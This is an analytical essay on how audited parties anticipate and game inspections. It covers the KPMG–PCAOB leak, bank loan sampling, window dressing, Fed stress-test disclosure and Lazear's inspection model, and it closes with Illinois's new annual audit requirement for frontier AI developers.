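In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. Before leaving, Sweet copied confidential PCAOB documents, including the list of KPMG audits the board planned to inspect that year, the areas it would focus on and its criteria for choosing audits. Within weeks of arriving at KPMG, Sweet gave the list to Thomas Whittle, the partner in charge of dealing with inspections, who sent it to David Middendorf, the head of audit quality.

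By then KPMG had locked all but two of the listed files, and it seems to have changed none of them. Instead, Whittle had Sweet tell some partners why the PCAOB had picked their audits, so they could prepare better answers. Sweet also gave the selection criteria to a consultant KPMG had hired to predict the next year's choices.

The second leak came early enough for KPMG to alter the files. Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB inspector, had joined KPMG in August 2015. On 28 March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a former colleague who was angry at missing a promotion, phoned her from the PCAOB and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients, most of them banks. KPMG had issued its opinions on these clients, but the 45 days had not run out.

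Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the audit files for seven of the banks. KPMG already had an internal programme monitoring its audits of these banks' allowances for loan losses, the amounts banks set aside for loans they don't expect to recover. The reviewers proposed edits, and the audit teams decided which to make. To hide the review's purpose, David Britt, a partner who co-led the banking group, told the teams on all 35 audits in the programme that it was routine. This was preparation theatre, because editing the files could impress an inspector without improving the audits on which KPMG had based its opinions.

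In January 2017 Wada supplied a preliminary list for that year, and KPMG assigned extra head-office staff to two of the audits on it. In February he supplied the final list of 47 audits. They were still in progress, so KPMG could have done much more to improve them. Middendorf called the information "too good not to use". When Sweet warned one partner about a coming inspection, the partner suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB.

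KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty for its illicit use of PCAOB data and for widespread cheating on its internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). KPMG now locks its files within two business days of issuing an opinion, which leaves much less time to use a leaked list.

Sweet, Holder, Britt and Whittle pleaded guilty. Middendorf and Wada went to trial, and in March 2019 a jury acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, but both remained free on bail while they appealed.

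To prove wire fraud, prosecutors had to show that the scheme was aimed at obtaining property. In December 2022 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled in another case that confidential information about a health agency's planned regulations was not property. Prosecutors then conceded in a *Motion Information Statement* that they had not shown the inspection lists to be property either, because the lists had value only for regulating. The appeals court sent the case back in December 2023 so that prosecutors could drop the charges, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. The trial judge also threw out the convictions of the four who had pleaded guilty, as Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports.

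These decisions depended on the meaning of "property" and did not cast doubt on what KPMG had admitted. They are awkward for any inspectorate that relies on secrecy, because an inspection list can be extremely valuable to an auditee without counting as property under this law.

### What the list was worth

In the 2016 inspection, the PCAOB made no comments on how KPMG had audited banks' general allowance for loan losses, an area of KPMG's work it had often criticised before. It singled out two of the bank audits that Sweet had reviewed as so good that it wanted to find out why. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other KPMG bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in this area in six of them.

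If the seven reviewed audits and the ten replacements had been equally likely to fail, all six failures would have been among the replacements only about one time in 60. The list therefore probably made a large difference. Inspectors who had just learned of a deception may also have read the replacement files more strictly, which could explain some of the gap.

We can infer little about KPMG's other audits from this comparison. Even if the PCAOB drew the ten replacements at random, six failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent. The failures also all concern one difficult item, loan losses at banks, and an audit team that struggled with it might have had no trouble with a retailer's stock. The case does not show how other firms achieved their results.

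Auditors can also prepare selectively without breaking any law. The largest firms inspect their own audits, and Aobdia and Petacchi found in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth* that these inspections are highly predictable. Partners can work out when the firm will inspect them and which of their audits it will choose, and their teams concentrate their effort on that audit. If it passes, effort returns to its earlier level. The extra effort was not associated with any change in the quality of the client's financial reporting.

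### Predicting inspections from public data

An outsider can also predict many of the PCAOB's choices. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process*, a study in *Management Science*, used logs that record which internet addresses opened company filings on the SEC's public database. The researchers identified the PCAOB's addresses and saw which companies its staff had looked up between 2007 and 2016. This gave them 46,101 observations, each covering one company in one year.

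To check whether the searches were related to inspections, the researchers looked at smaller audit firms, which the PCAOB inspects only every three years. Search activity was 61 to 132 per cent higher in inspection years, according to George Mason University. The KPMG case provided a second check, because transcripts from Middendorf's trial named 40 clients that had been on the PCAOB's list, and searches had risen for these companies too.

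The researchers used the KPMG names to build a model that predicts, from public data alone, which clients of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) will have their audits inspected. Min Shen, one of the researchers, said the PCAOB inspects the audits of very large companies such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase almost every year. Events such as a change of auditor, a bankruptcy or a restatement (a correction of accounts already published) also attract its attention.

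A new chief financial officer raised the estimated chance of inspection by an average of 2.6 percentage points, slightly more than a restatement or a new auditor did, while a new chief executive lowered it by 0.4 points. Shen reasons that chief executives leave for many reasons, but a chief financial officer's departure may point to trouble with the accounts. Letters in which the SEC questions a company's filings were associated with more searches by the PCAOB, but not with a higher estimated chance of inspection.

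Aobdia, Li and colleagues, in *Internet Appendix (IA) For "Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process"*, report that the model scored 0.961 on KPMG's 2016 audits. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one audit that the PCAOB inspected and one that it didn't, the model would rate the inspected one higher about 96 times in 100. The score probably overstates how well the model would predict other inspections, because the researchers tested it on the same audits they used to build it, and only about 40 of those had been inspected. An earlier study with data from an audit firm reached 0.78, though the two scores are not directly comparable.

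If the PCAOB is good at finding risky audits, the companies whose audits it inspects should have to restate their accounts more often later. The study found no such link for the inspections its model inferred. The number of PCAOB searches did predict later restatements, but only modestly.

This result is weaker evidence of bad targeting than it seems. The PCAOB looks for poor audits, and a company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was poor. Auditors may also do their best work on audits they expect to be inspected, which would make the accounts more reliable and hide that the PCAOB had chosen a risky company.

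The researchers also tested whether public data could have guided the PCAOB better. They trained a model on four years of data at a time and used it to predict which accounts from 2012 to 2016 would later need correcting. The model scored 0.61 on the same scale, compared with 0.59 for the PCAOB's searches. Aobdia and colleagues conclude that the PCAOB could have been more precise. The improvement is small, though, and among clients of the smaller audit firms, the PCAOB's searches did slightly better than the model.

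### Is it a mistake to follow the obvious signs?

The researchers argue that the PCAOB relies too much on conspicuous events that already signal a poor audit. They suggest it may do so to limit political backlash, since few people would blame an inspector for examining a company that has just corrected its accounts. Shen describes the approach as reactive rather than pre-emptive.

Such signs are easy to observe, and some of them make errors more likely, so inspectors have good reason to follow them. If auditors know that a finance chief's departure tends to bring an inspection, they have a reason to take extra care with that client. Predictability is useful here because it directs auditors' effort to where it is needed.

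Predictable selection does harm at companies where nothing conspicuous has happened, because their auditors can guess that nobody will open the file. Inspections would also reveal the most at these companies. After a restatement, investors already know that something went wrong, whereas a weak audit of a company with no such event may stay hidden for years. It is therefore sensible for inspectors to choose many audits based on conspicuous events, but they have to choose a meaningful share at random.

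The PCAOB now selects some of the audits it inspects at random. It was still considering this at the end of 2015 (Whitehouse 2015), so the search logs mostly cover selections made before then. With 12 of 64 audits at a Big Four firm now chosen at random, the same model would probably predict its selections less well.

### Why did deficiency rates fall?

The PCAOB's recent results are hard to interpret partly because auditors can learn what it looks for. In both 2022 and 2023, 26 per cent of the Big Four audits it inspected had Part I.A deficiencies. The rate fell to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026) gives the 2025 rates as 5 per cent for Deloitte and EY, 9 per cent for PwC and 13 per cent for KPMG. EY's rate was 37 per cent in 2023.

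George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, examined the figures in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). He put the odds that chance alone produced the last year's fall in the rate at 1 in 14,000. That points to real causes, but the rate doesn't show which ones.

Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, a proposal for a study, write the probability of a reported deficiency as

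r = q × π

where π is the probability that a deficiency exists and q is the probability that the PCAOB detects and reports it. Suppose that 25 per cent of inspected audits are deficient and the PCAOB reports 80 per cent of those, which gives a rate of 20 per cent. The rate drops to 8 per cent if the share of deficient audits falls to 10 per cent. It also drops to 8 per cent if the audits stay as they are and the PCAOB reports only 32 per cent of the deficient ones.

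The firms say their audits have got better. EY credits its "transformation", according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won't Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) reported that George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, also credited the firms' efforts when he announced in September 2025 that early results showed a decline.

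Kramer suspects the regulator has become more lenient. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can challenge findings in a draft report, and Kramer thinks the board may have removed some. He points out that the four reports on the previous year's inspections all had the same date, while the latest four were spread over nine weeks. EY's report came last. Its rate had fallen the most, and the PCAOB's new chair used to work at EY. Kramer admits he is speculating about a confidential process.

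Botic's announcement counts somewhat against this theory, because it came months before the new chair took office. Kramer suspects that the PCAOB favours the largest and most influential firms, which is compatible with the high deficiency rates found elsewhere. The next two largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 per cent in 2025. In a separate programme, inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they examined, down from more than 75 per cent the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

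The PCAOB may also have chosen easier audits. It warns that its selection is not representative and that the mix changes from year to year, so the results may not be comparable. Its reports allow a partial check because they give the number of deficient audits that inspectors had selected by risk. The table combines the figures for KPMG with those in PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026).

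| Inspection year | Deficient audits among those chosen by risk | Deficient audits among random and target-team choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 28 of 128 (22%) | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| 2024 | 28 of 144 (19%) | 4 of 47 (9%) |
| 2025 | 16 of 144 (11%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |

In 2023 the audits that inspectors chose by risk were hardly worse than the rest, which fits the doubts raised in the study about the PCAOB's targeting. The rate in the last column fell too, from 9 in 43 to 1 in 48. These numbers are small, but a change this large would happen by chance less than one time in 100. A change in how the PCAOB scores risk can't explain it, because inspectors did not choose these audits by risk. So a change in selection is unlikely to be the main reason for the fall, although the target team, which made about a quarter of these choices, does change its topics.

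Finally, auditors may have learned which parts of a file inspectors open. In 2025 inspectors examined revenue in 143 of the 192 audits they reviewed at these three firms, so an audit team could safely assume they would look at it. Among the KPMG audits in which inspectors examined investment securities, they found deficiencies in 7 of 13 in 2023, 2 of 11 in 2024, and none of 10 in 2025. KPMG may well have become better at auditing securities, which would benefit investors, but it doesn't follow that the rest of the file improved as much.

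One result at KPMG hints that it did not. Inspectors examined "other assets" only once in each of the two previous years. In 2025 they did so in four audits and found deficiencies in two, compared with 1 in 43 for revenue. Four audits are too few to establish a pattern, and inspectors may have chosen to examine "other assets" in those audits because something already looked wrong.

### What a published random rate could add

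James Doty, the PCAOB's chairman in 2015, asked whether random selection could help it "make better inferences about how pervasive audit deficiencies may be", Whitehouse reported. The PCAOB now selects some audits at random, but its reports on the Big Four firms do not give a separate deficiency rate for those audits. The last column of the table is only a rough substitute, because it also includes the target team's choices.

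A separate rate would estimate how common deficient audits are among all of a firm's clients, much as the IRS's random audits do for tax returns. It would also stay comparable over time if the PCAOB changed its risk criteria. Twelve audits per firm are too few for a useful yearly figure, since even if all 12 were clean, the firm's true rate of deficient audits could be as high as 22 per cent. If all 48 audits across the Big Four were clean, the rate for the group could be as high as about 6 per cent, provided that every audit had the same chance of selection. If the chances differed, the PCAOB would have to weight the results.

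Even with a perfect random sample, the PCAOB could not tell whether audits had improved or inspectors had become more lenient, because either would lower the deficiency rate. To separate the two, it would have to hold the standard of judgement constant. It could give one team a mixture of files from 2023 and 2025, without the earlier verdicts, and see whether the newer audits are better. To find out whether auditors have only learned which topics inspectors usually examine, it would also have to choose at random which parts of each file to open.

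In June 2026, the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans to revamp the inspection programme, according to Accounting Today. If the methods change before the PCAOB publishes a random rate under the old ones, it will be even harder to find out what happened in 2025.

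## Known dates and published tests in bank supervision

Bank supervisors also use both random and hand-picked samples. In the United States, examiners have long had written guidance on what they can learn from each, and they use it in one of their basic tasks, reading loan files.

### Which loans to read

A bank may have made thousands of loans, and examiners open only some of the files to check, for example, whether the bank made sure that borrowers could repay. *Sampling Methodologies*, a handbook for examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, distinguishes two ways of choosing the files. In a judgemental sample, the examiner picks them deliberately, perhaps taking the largest loans or a type of lending that is new to the bank. A statistical sample is drawn at random. Examiners may use a judgemental sample to inform their conclusions,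 but only a statistical sample lets them infer anything about the whole population of loans.

An examiner can't generalize from a hand-picked sample to all of a bank's loans, and this matters most when the examiner finds nothing wrong. If an examiner picks 30 loans by hand and finds six for which nobody verified the borrower's income, the bank has six real failures to answer for, even though the examiner can't say that a fifth of all its loans have the same fault. If all 30 are sound, the result is reassuring only if the examiner looked in the right place, and the sample provides no way to check that.

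For statistical samples, the OCC gives examiners look-up tables of sample sizes and upper confidence bounds, according to a bulletin from OCC (2020). An upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate that is still plausible after seeing the sample. If n loans all turn out to be sound, the 95 per cent bound is the failure rate p at which a clean sample would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

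(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an examiner reads 60 loans and all are clean, the upper bound on the share of bad loans is 4.9 per cent. It rises to 7.7 per cent if one of the 60 is bad and to 10.1 per cent if two are. An examiner who reads only 15 loans and finds no bad ones has a bound of 18 per cent, which is little help in judging a bank that could fail if a tenth of its borrowers stopped paying.

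Examiners can combine a representative sample with a judgemental one. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Examination Handbook* (1995) told examiners of savings and loan associations to pick assets at a fixed interval, such as every twentieth loan on a list. It also told them to consider adding a judgemental sample of very large assets that the interval had missed. The handbook called the first sample representative and warned examiners not to confuse it with a random sample. The difference matters because a bank that knows the list, the interval and the starting point can work out which files the examiner will open. Choosing the starting loan at random from the first twenty prevents this.

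Suppose a bank has 2,000 business loans, and the 20 largest make up 40 per cent of the money it has lent. An examiner reads all 20 and a random sample of 60 from the other 1,980. Five of the large loans are bad, and none of the 60 are. Combining the results gives a rate of 6 per cent (5 in 80), which describes neither group. Separately, the results show that a quarter of the 20 largest loans are bad and that probably no more than about 95 of the others are.

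### Looking safe on the last day of the quarter

A loan file records a decision the bank made months or years ago. Supervisors also rely on figures that banks report for a particular day, and a bank can change some of those figures overnight.

A bank's leverage ratio is its capital (roughly, its shareholders' money) divided by its total assets. A bank with $40 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of assets has a ratio of 4 per cent. If it sheds $200 billion of assets for one night, its ratio that night is 5 per cent. Shrinking temporarily to report a better figure is called window dressing.

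Banks often use the repo market to shrink their balance sheets before a known reporting date. In this market, a dealer borrows cash by selling securities and promising to buy them back, often the next day. A dealer that lets these loans lapse shrinks at once and can grow again a day later. *Short-Term Funding Markets and Systemic Risk* (Munyan, 2015) recounts how the investment bank Lehman Brothers used repos to hide up to $50 billion at the end of each quarter before its collapse in September 2008. Lehman's scheme, known as Repo 105, recorded the loans as sales.

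A bank can also window-dress by actually shrinking for a few days, rather than hiding assets through its accounting as Lehman did. Using confidential regulatory data, *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015) found that non-US banks with relatively low capital ratios withdrew an average of $170 billion before each quarter-end from the US tri-party repo market, in which a third party handles the securities and the cash. The withdrawals were about 10 per cent of the market and more than double the $76 billion by which it had shrunk during the turmoil of 2008. The banks returned as soon as the new quarter began. According to the Office of Financial Research's *Seasonality in Repo Markets Described in Latest Working Paper* (2015), they were trying to reduce their capital requirements, particularly under the leverage ratio.

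American dealers had much less reason to do this. *How Has Monetary and Regulatory Policy Affected Trading Relationships* explains that foreign dealers' leverage ratios depended on their positions at the end of the quarter, while American dealers reported ratios based on daily activity. Both groups borrowed in the same market on the same dates, so a general shortage of cash at quarter-end would not explain why foreign dealers in particular withdrew.

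The two groups also differ in other ways, but evidence from a rule change supports the same conclusion. After the financial crisis, regulators agreed new capital standards, known as Basel III, but introduced them differently across regions. *The Regulatory and Monetary Policy Nexus in the Repo Market*, a study of individual repo transactions, found that these regional differences increased window dressing by European dealers by 80 per cent.

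The practice also forced the money funds that lend to these dealers to find somewhere else to put their cash. Some could lend to the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), through a special facility. When European dealers withdrew, these funds cut their private lending by almost half and lent to the Fed instead. Funds that could not use the facility lent 15 per cent less to European dealers.

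Banks in Europe do the same. *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, a European Central Bank working paper, used confidential data on individual transactions and found sizeable, long-lasting reductions in euro repos around quarter-ends. It concluded that regulators should limit banks' ability to window-dress.

The obvious remedy is to measure average assets over the whole quarter. If the bank in the example sheds $200 billion for one day in 90, its average assets fall from $1,000 billion to $997.8 billion, and its ratio rises from 4 to 4.01 per cent. To report 5 per cent, it would have to keep its assets at $800 billion all quarter. The bank still knows the dates, but window dressing has little effect on the ratio because every day counts equally.

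A supervisor could get much the same effect by picking one day at random after the quarter ends. The bank would not know which day to prepare for, and over many quarters the results would match the average. In any one quarter, though, the day picked might be unusual. Averaging avoids this if the supervisor can get reliable daily figures. An inspector can't collect daily figures on whether workers in a drug factory follow procedures, so the FDA has to rely more on surprise.

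### How the Fed tests banks for a crisis

A bank can report a good ratio all year and still lose most of its capital in a recession. The Fed therefore puts large banks through a stress test. The largest take part every year, and some smaller ones generally every other year. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes how it works:

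1. The Fed writes a scenario for a severe recession. Unemployment rises to at least 10 per cent, and the prices of houses, commercial property and shares fall.
2. It takes each bank's balance sheet as of a fixed date, which for years was 31 December. It assumes that the balance sheet stays the same throughout the crisis, so that a bank can't "shrink to health".
3. Using 21 models, it projects the bank's revenue, costs and losses over nine quarters.
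4. It finds the lowest point that the bank's capital ratio reaches. This ratio divides the bank's capital by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

Since 2020 the result has helped to set how much capital a bank must hold. Part of that requirement is the stress capital buffer:

buffer = max(largest projected fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of dividends, 2.5%)

If a bank's capital ratio falls by 2.8 percentage points in the Fed's stress test and its planned dividends come to 0.6 points, its buffer is the sum of the two, 3.4 per cent. If the ratio falls by only 1.6 points, the sum is 2.2, so the minimum of 2.5 per cent applies. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the 0.9-point difference between these buffers is $4.5 billion of capital that it could pay out to shareholders or use to support more lending, so banks have good reason to want to know how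 the Fed calculates the fall.

The falls in this example are those the Fed projected for all tested banks combined in 2024 and 2026, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026). The improvement came mainly from higher projected revenue, due in large part to higher interest rates, and projected losses had not fallen.

For several years, banks knew only some details of the test. The Fed had to tell them the scenario by 15 February, too late for them to change their 31 December balance sheets in response. From 2019, the Fed also described the structure of its models and the main variables in each, but not in enough detail for a bank to work out accurately how a change in its business would affect its result.

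### What the banks won

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would open the models and scenarios to public comment. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that industry groups representing banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs sued the Fed that same month for more transparency and a greater say in its rule-making. The largest banks had long wanted disclosure, and Hintze (2026) notes that they had an ally inside the Fed in Randal Quarles, vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021.

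In April 2025 the Fed proposed to average each bank's stress test results over two years. In October it published the stress test models, including their equations, variables and coefficients, the assumptions behind them and the alternatives it had considered. It proposed to do this every year, to invite comments on any material change to a model, and to answer substantive comments before using the new version. It would also publish each year's draft scenarios by 15 October and allow at least 30 days for comment, according to a summary by KPMG.

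For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted scenarios in February that were "substantially similar" to its October drafts, but it mostly used the 2025 models. It left banks' existing buffers in place until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took the comments into account. In June, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported hypothetical losses of more than $708 billion.

The Fed's board adopted the reforms by 6 votes to 1 on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules are largely the same as the proposals. The public can comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. Averaging will begin in 2028, so that it uses only results from models that have been through public comment. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sudden market shocks each year instead of one,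 and the shock that produces the larger loss will count.

The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Simple arithmetic gives the same reduction. If x is the result for a year, the unaveraged requirement changes by x₃ − x₂ from the second year to the third. With averaging it changes by:

(x₃ + x₂)/2 − (x₂ + x₁)/2 = (x₃ − x₁)/2

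If results vary independently from year to year, averaging two years of them makes the yearly change half as large on average. But the Levy Economics Institute objects that averaging delays the response when results follow a trend. If the projected fall in capital jumped from 1.6 to 3 points because banks had become more fragile, the averaged figure for that year would be only 2.3.

Averaging the results of two annual tests does not stop a bank from preparing for both, whereas averaging its daily assets over a quarter makes it unprofitable to look good for only one day.

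### Should banks see the models?

The banks' best argument is that keeping the calculation hidden is unfair. The test helps set a legal requirement worth billions of dollars, and a bank that can't see the calculation can't check it for mistakes or challenge it properly. Their legal case was similar, since agencies normally let the public comment on the rules behind binding requirements.

Secrecy also makes planning harder. A bank considering expanding its credit-card business wants to know how much more capital it would need. If it has to guess, it may hold more than necessary or turn down good borrowers. The Federal Reserve also expects academics and analysts to find ways to improve the models, and investors to use the published information to judge banks' risks better.

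Critics worry that banks will game the test. Suppose a published model projects losses of 6 per cent on mortgages worth more than 80 per cent of the house's value and 2 per cent on all others. A bank could move $10 billion of lending from 81 to 80 per cent and cut its projected losses by $400 million, although its borrowers would be hardly any safer. It could also make the loans riskier in a way the model leaves out. The IRS would have the same problem if it published the size of deduction that triggers an audit.

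A second worry about publishing the model is that banks will hold similar portfolios. Every model underestimates the risk of some assets. If banks can't see the model, they will make different guesses about which assets those are, but if it is published, they will all know. Suppose the model projects a loss of 2 per cent on a type of bond that would lose 7 per cent in a crisis. If ten banks each move $20 billion into these bonds, each will lose $1 billion more than the test projected, and all will want to sell at the same time. The banking system could therefore become more fragile even if each bank looked safe in the test.

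Michael Barr, the only board member who voted against the reforms, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants to stop using the test to set capital requirements at all. He would rather have supervisors use it flexibly to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and make banks correct problems.

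Publishing the models may do less harm than critics fear, because they were never completely secret. Banks already had general descriptions of them and could compare these with their own results each year. The banks with the most analysts could probably learn the most from this comparison, so secrecy may also have favoured the largest banks.

The Fed also proposed moving the balance-sheet date from 31 December to 30 September, so that banks could not adjust the tested balance sheets after seeing the draft scenarios in October. With the December date, they would have had more than two months to do so. Choosing which audits to inspect after the audit firm has locked its files gives similar protection.

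For the test of trading positions, however, the Fed picks a new date each year, and it proposed to widen the range of possible dates. Its stated reason is that markets can fall suddenly at any time, but a changing date also makes it harder for banks to cut their positions just for the test. A changing date protects less if it falls after the draft shocks come out, because banks could then adjust their positions to those shocks. Using two shocks makes that harder, since a position that does well in one may do badly in the other.

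But even with a balance-sheet date in September, banks can still prepare for the parts of the scenario that are the same every year. Along with the models, the Fed is publishing more guidance on how it sets variables such as interest rates and prices, which will make future scenarios easier to predict. Banks can already anticipate one weakness, which the Levy Economics Institute has pointed out. Interest rates fall as unemployment rises in the Fed's scenarios, so the test leaves out a recession in which inflation keeps rates high. In such a recession, fixed-rate bonds would lose value just as more borrowers stopped paying. To fix this weakness, the Fed would have to vary the kind of crisis it tests, because anyone can see the omission in the scenarios even if the equations are secret.

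### When to say where the police are

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), Lazear studied when inspectors should announce what they will check, and made a case for concentrating scarce inspections. In his example, the police can watch only 10 miles of a 100-mile road. Speeding on any one mile is worth 5 to a driver, and the police fine anyone they catch.

If the police keep their positions secret, a speeding driver has a 10 per cent chance of being caught on each mile. With a fine of 100, the expected cost of speeding is 10 per mile, which is more than the driver gains from it, so drivers obey the limit everywhere. With a fine of 40, the expected cost is only 4, so they speed everywhere. If the police announce their positions, drivers with either fine slow down on the 10 patrolled miles and speed on the other 90.

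| Fine | Expected cost of speeding if positions are secret | Miles without speeding: secret positions | Miles without speeding: announced positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 40 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

Secrecy works if the chance of being caught is above the threshold b/F from the earlier ticket example. In Lazear's example, secrecy deters everyone when the fine is above 50. With a fine between 5 and 50, announcing is better because it deters drivers on at least some of the road. Below 5, neither works. Lazear applied the same reasoning to schools. Pupils who find learning hard may give up on a broad syllabus but will learn a short list if they know it will be tested. Stronger pupils learn more if they don't know the questions in advance.

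The case for announcing depends on drivers being alike. Suppose speeding is worth only 3 to one driver in five. With a fine of 40, secret patrols still deter these drivers on all 100 miles, so 20 per cent of all driving is within the limit, compared with only 10 per cent if the police announce their positions. An inspector who can't deter the worst offenders may do better to keep the sample secret if enough other people are close to complying.

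The police can also announce a general area instead of their exact positions. With a fine of 40, they could say that all 10 patrols will be somewhere on a particular stretch of 79 miles. The chance of being caught on any of those miles is then 10/79, or 12.7 per cent, and the expected fine is 5.06, just enough to deter speeding. Drivers obey the limit on 79 miles instead of 10. Similarly, an inspectorate with too few staff to deter everyone could name the areas it will concentrate on and choose cases within them at random.

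A bank that becomes too cautious may refuse loans worth making, whereas Lazear's drivers lose nothing of value to society when they slow down. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), by Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, includes this loss in a model of stress testing. In their model, a bank that knows how the regulator's model works can game it by choosing risky assets that will pass the test, while a bank that doesn't know may avoid sound investments for fear of failing.

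For example, suppose a loan would earn a bank 3, and failing the test would cost it 20. If the bank thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the loan would make it fail, the expected cost is 4, so it turns the borrower down. If it knew the regulator's model, it would make the loan whenever it could do so and still pass the test, but it would also make a bad loan under the same condition.

Leitner and Williams show that the regulator can overcome this excessive caution by keeping its model secret and making the test easier. Even then, some disclosure may be best, for instance when a shortage of capital would not do much harm. Their results don't show whether the Fed was right to publish everything, which depends on how much sound lending was being prevented by secrecy and how much gaming disclosure will cause.

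### Publishing the standard but not the sample

These models suggest that an inspectorate should publish the standard it expects people to meet, but reveal its sample in advance only when secrecy can't deter violations. Drivers should know the speed limit even if they don't know where the police are. A bank should likewise know what counts as a properly documented loan, but not which 60 files the examiner will open.

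The stress test is a harder case because its models act partly as a standard, while its scenario is a sample. The models determine how much capital a bank needs for each risk, and banks can reasonably expect to know this. The scenario is one of many possible crises, so banks that can predict it have less reason to prepare for the others.

Keeping the scenario secret might not be enough to deter banks from taking those other risks. The main consequence for a bank that does badly in the test is having to hold more capital, which is a weaker deterrent than a large fine. If the bank thinks the Fed is unlikely to test a particular risk, it may take that risk anyway. By Lazear's reasoning, the Fed would then do better to announce the scenario, so that banks prepare for at least one serious crisis.

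The police in Lazear's example need more officers to watch more miles, but the Fed can run the same models on another scenario, which should cost little compared with sending people to inspect a bank. It could publish its models and test each bank against many different crises, including one in which interest rates stay high. It could then base the buffer on the worst results, as it will do with the two market shocks. That would probably raise capital requirements unless the Fed made each scenario milder, but a bank would find it much harder to prepare for the test without also preparing for a real crisis.

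## Who is audited, and when: rules and proposals for AI developers

A frontier AI developer can usually refuse an outside examination, whereas a large American bank can't refuse the Fed's stress test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) observes that developers that share confidential information mostly do so under private contracts and can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Lawmakers have begun to change this, but as of December 2026 no American law in force requires a developer to have its management of catastrophic risks audited.

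### Illinois will require a yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the third state to pass a safety law for large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an independent audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement a year later.

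The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Each developer must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

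The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not set a date for the audit or require unannounced checks, so the developer will normally know when the auditors are coming. It could bring in extra staff the month before to clear a backlog of alerts from its monitoring system. Auditors can counter this by examining how quickly staff handled alerts throughout the year, much as a bank supervisor can average daily figures over a quarter.

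The audit mainly tests whether a developer has kept the commitments in its own framework. The developer writes this framework, which has to cover ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and protects unreleased models from theft. A developer can therefore pass easily by committing to little, but may have deviations to report if it commits to a lot.

Auditors may see all "materials reasonably necessary" for their work. The Act does not mention interviews or tests of live systems, but auditors must assess the developer's internal controls in detail and could argue that this requires more than documents. The developer may require them to work on its premises and restrict what they note down or copy. Within those limits, auditors decide what to read, and their report must describe their method and the kind of information they reviewed.

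The developer has 30 days to publish the report. It may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The copy it sends to the state is also redacted.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that has to be audited, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. By the earlier threshold b/F, that fine can't deter a first violation worth more than $1 million to the company, even if detection is certain. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

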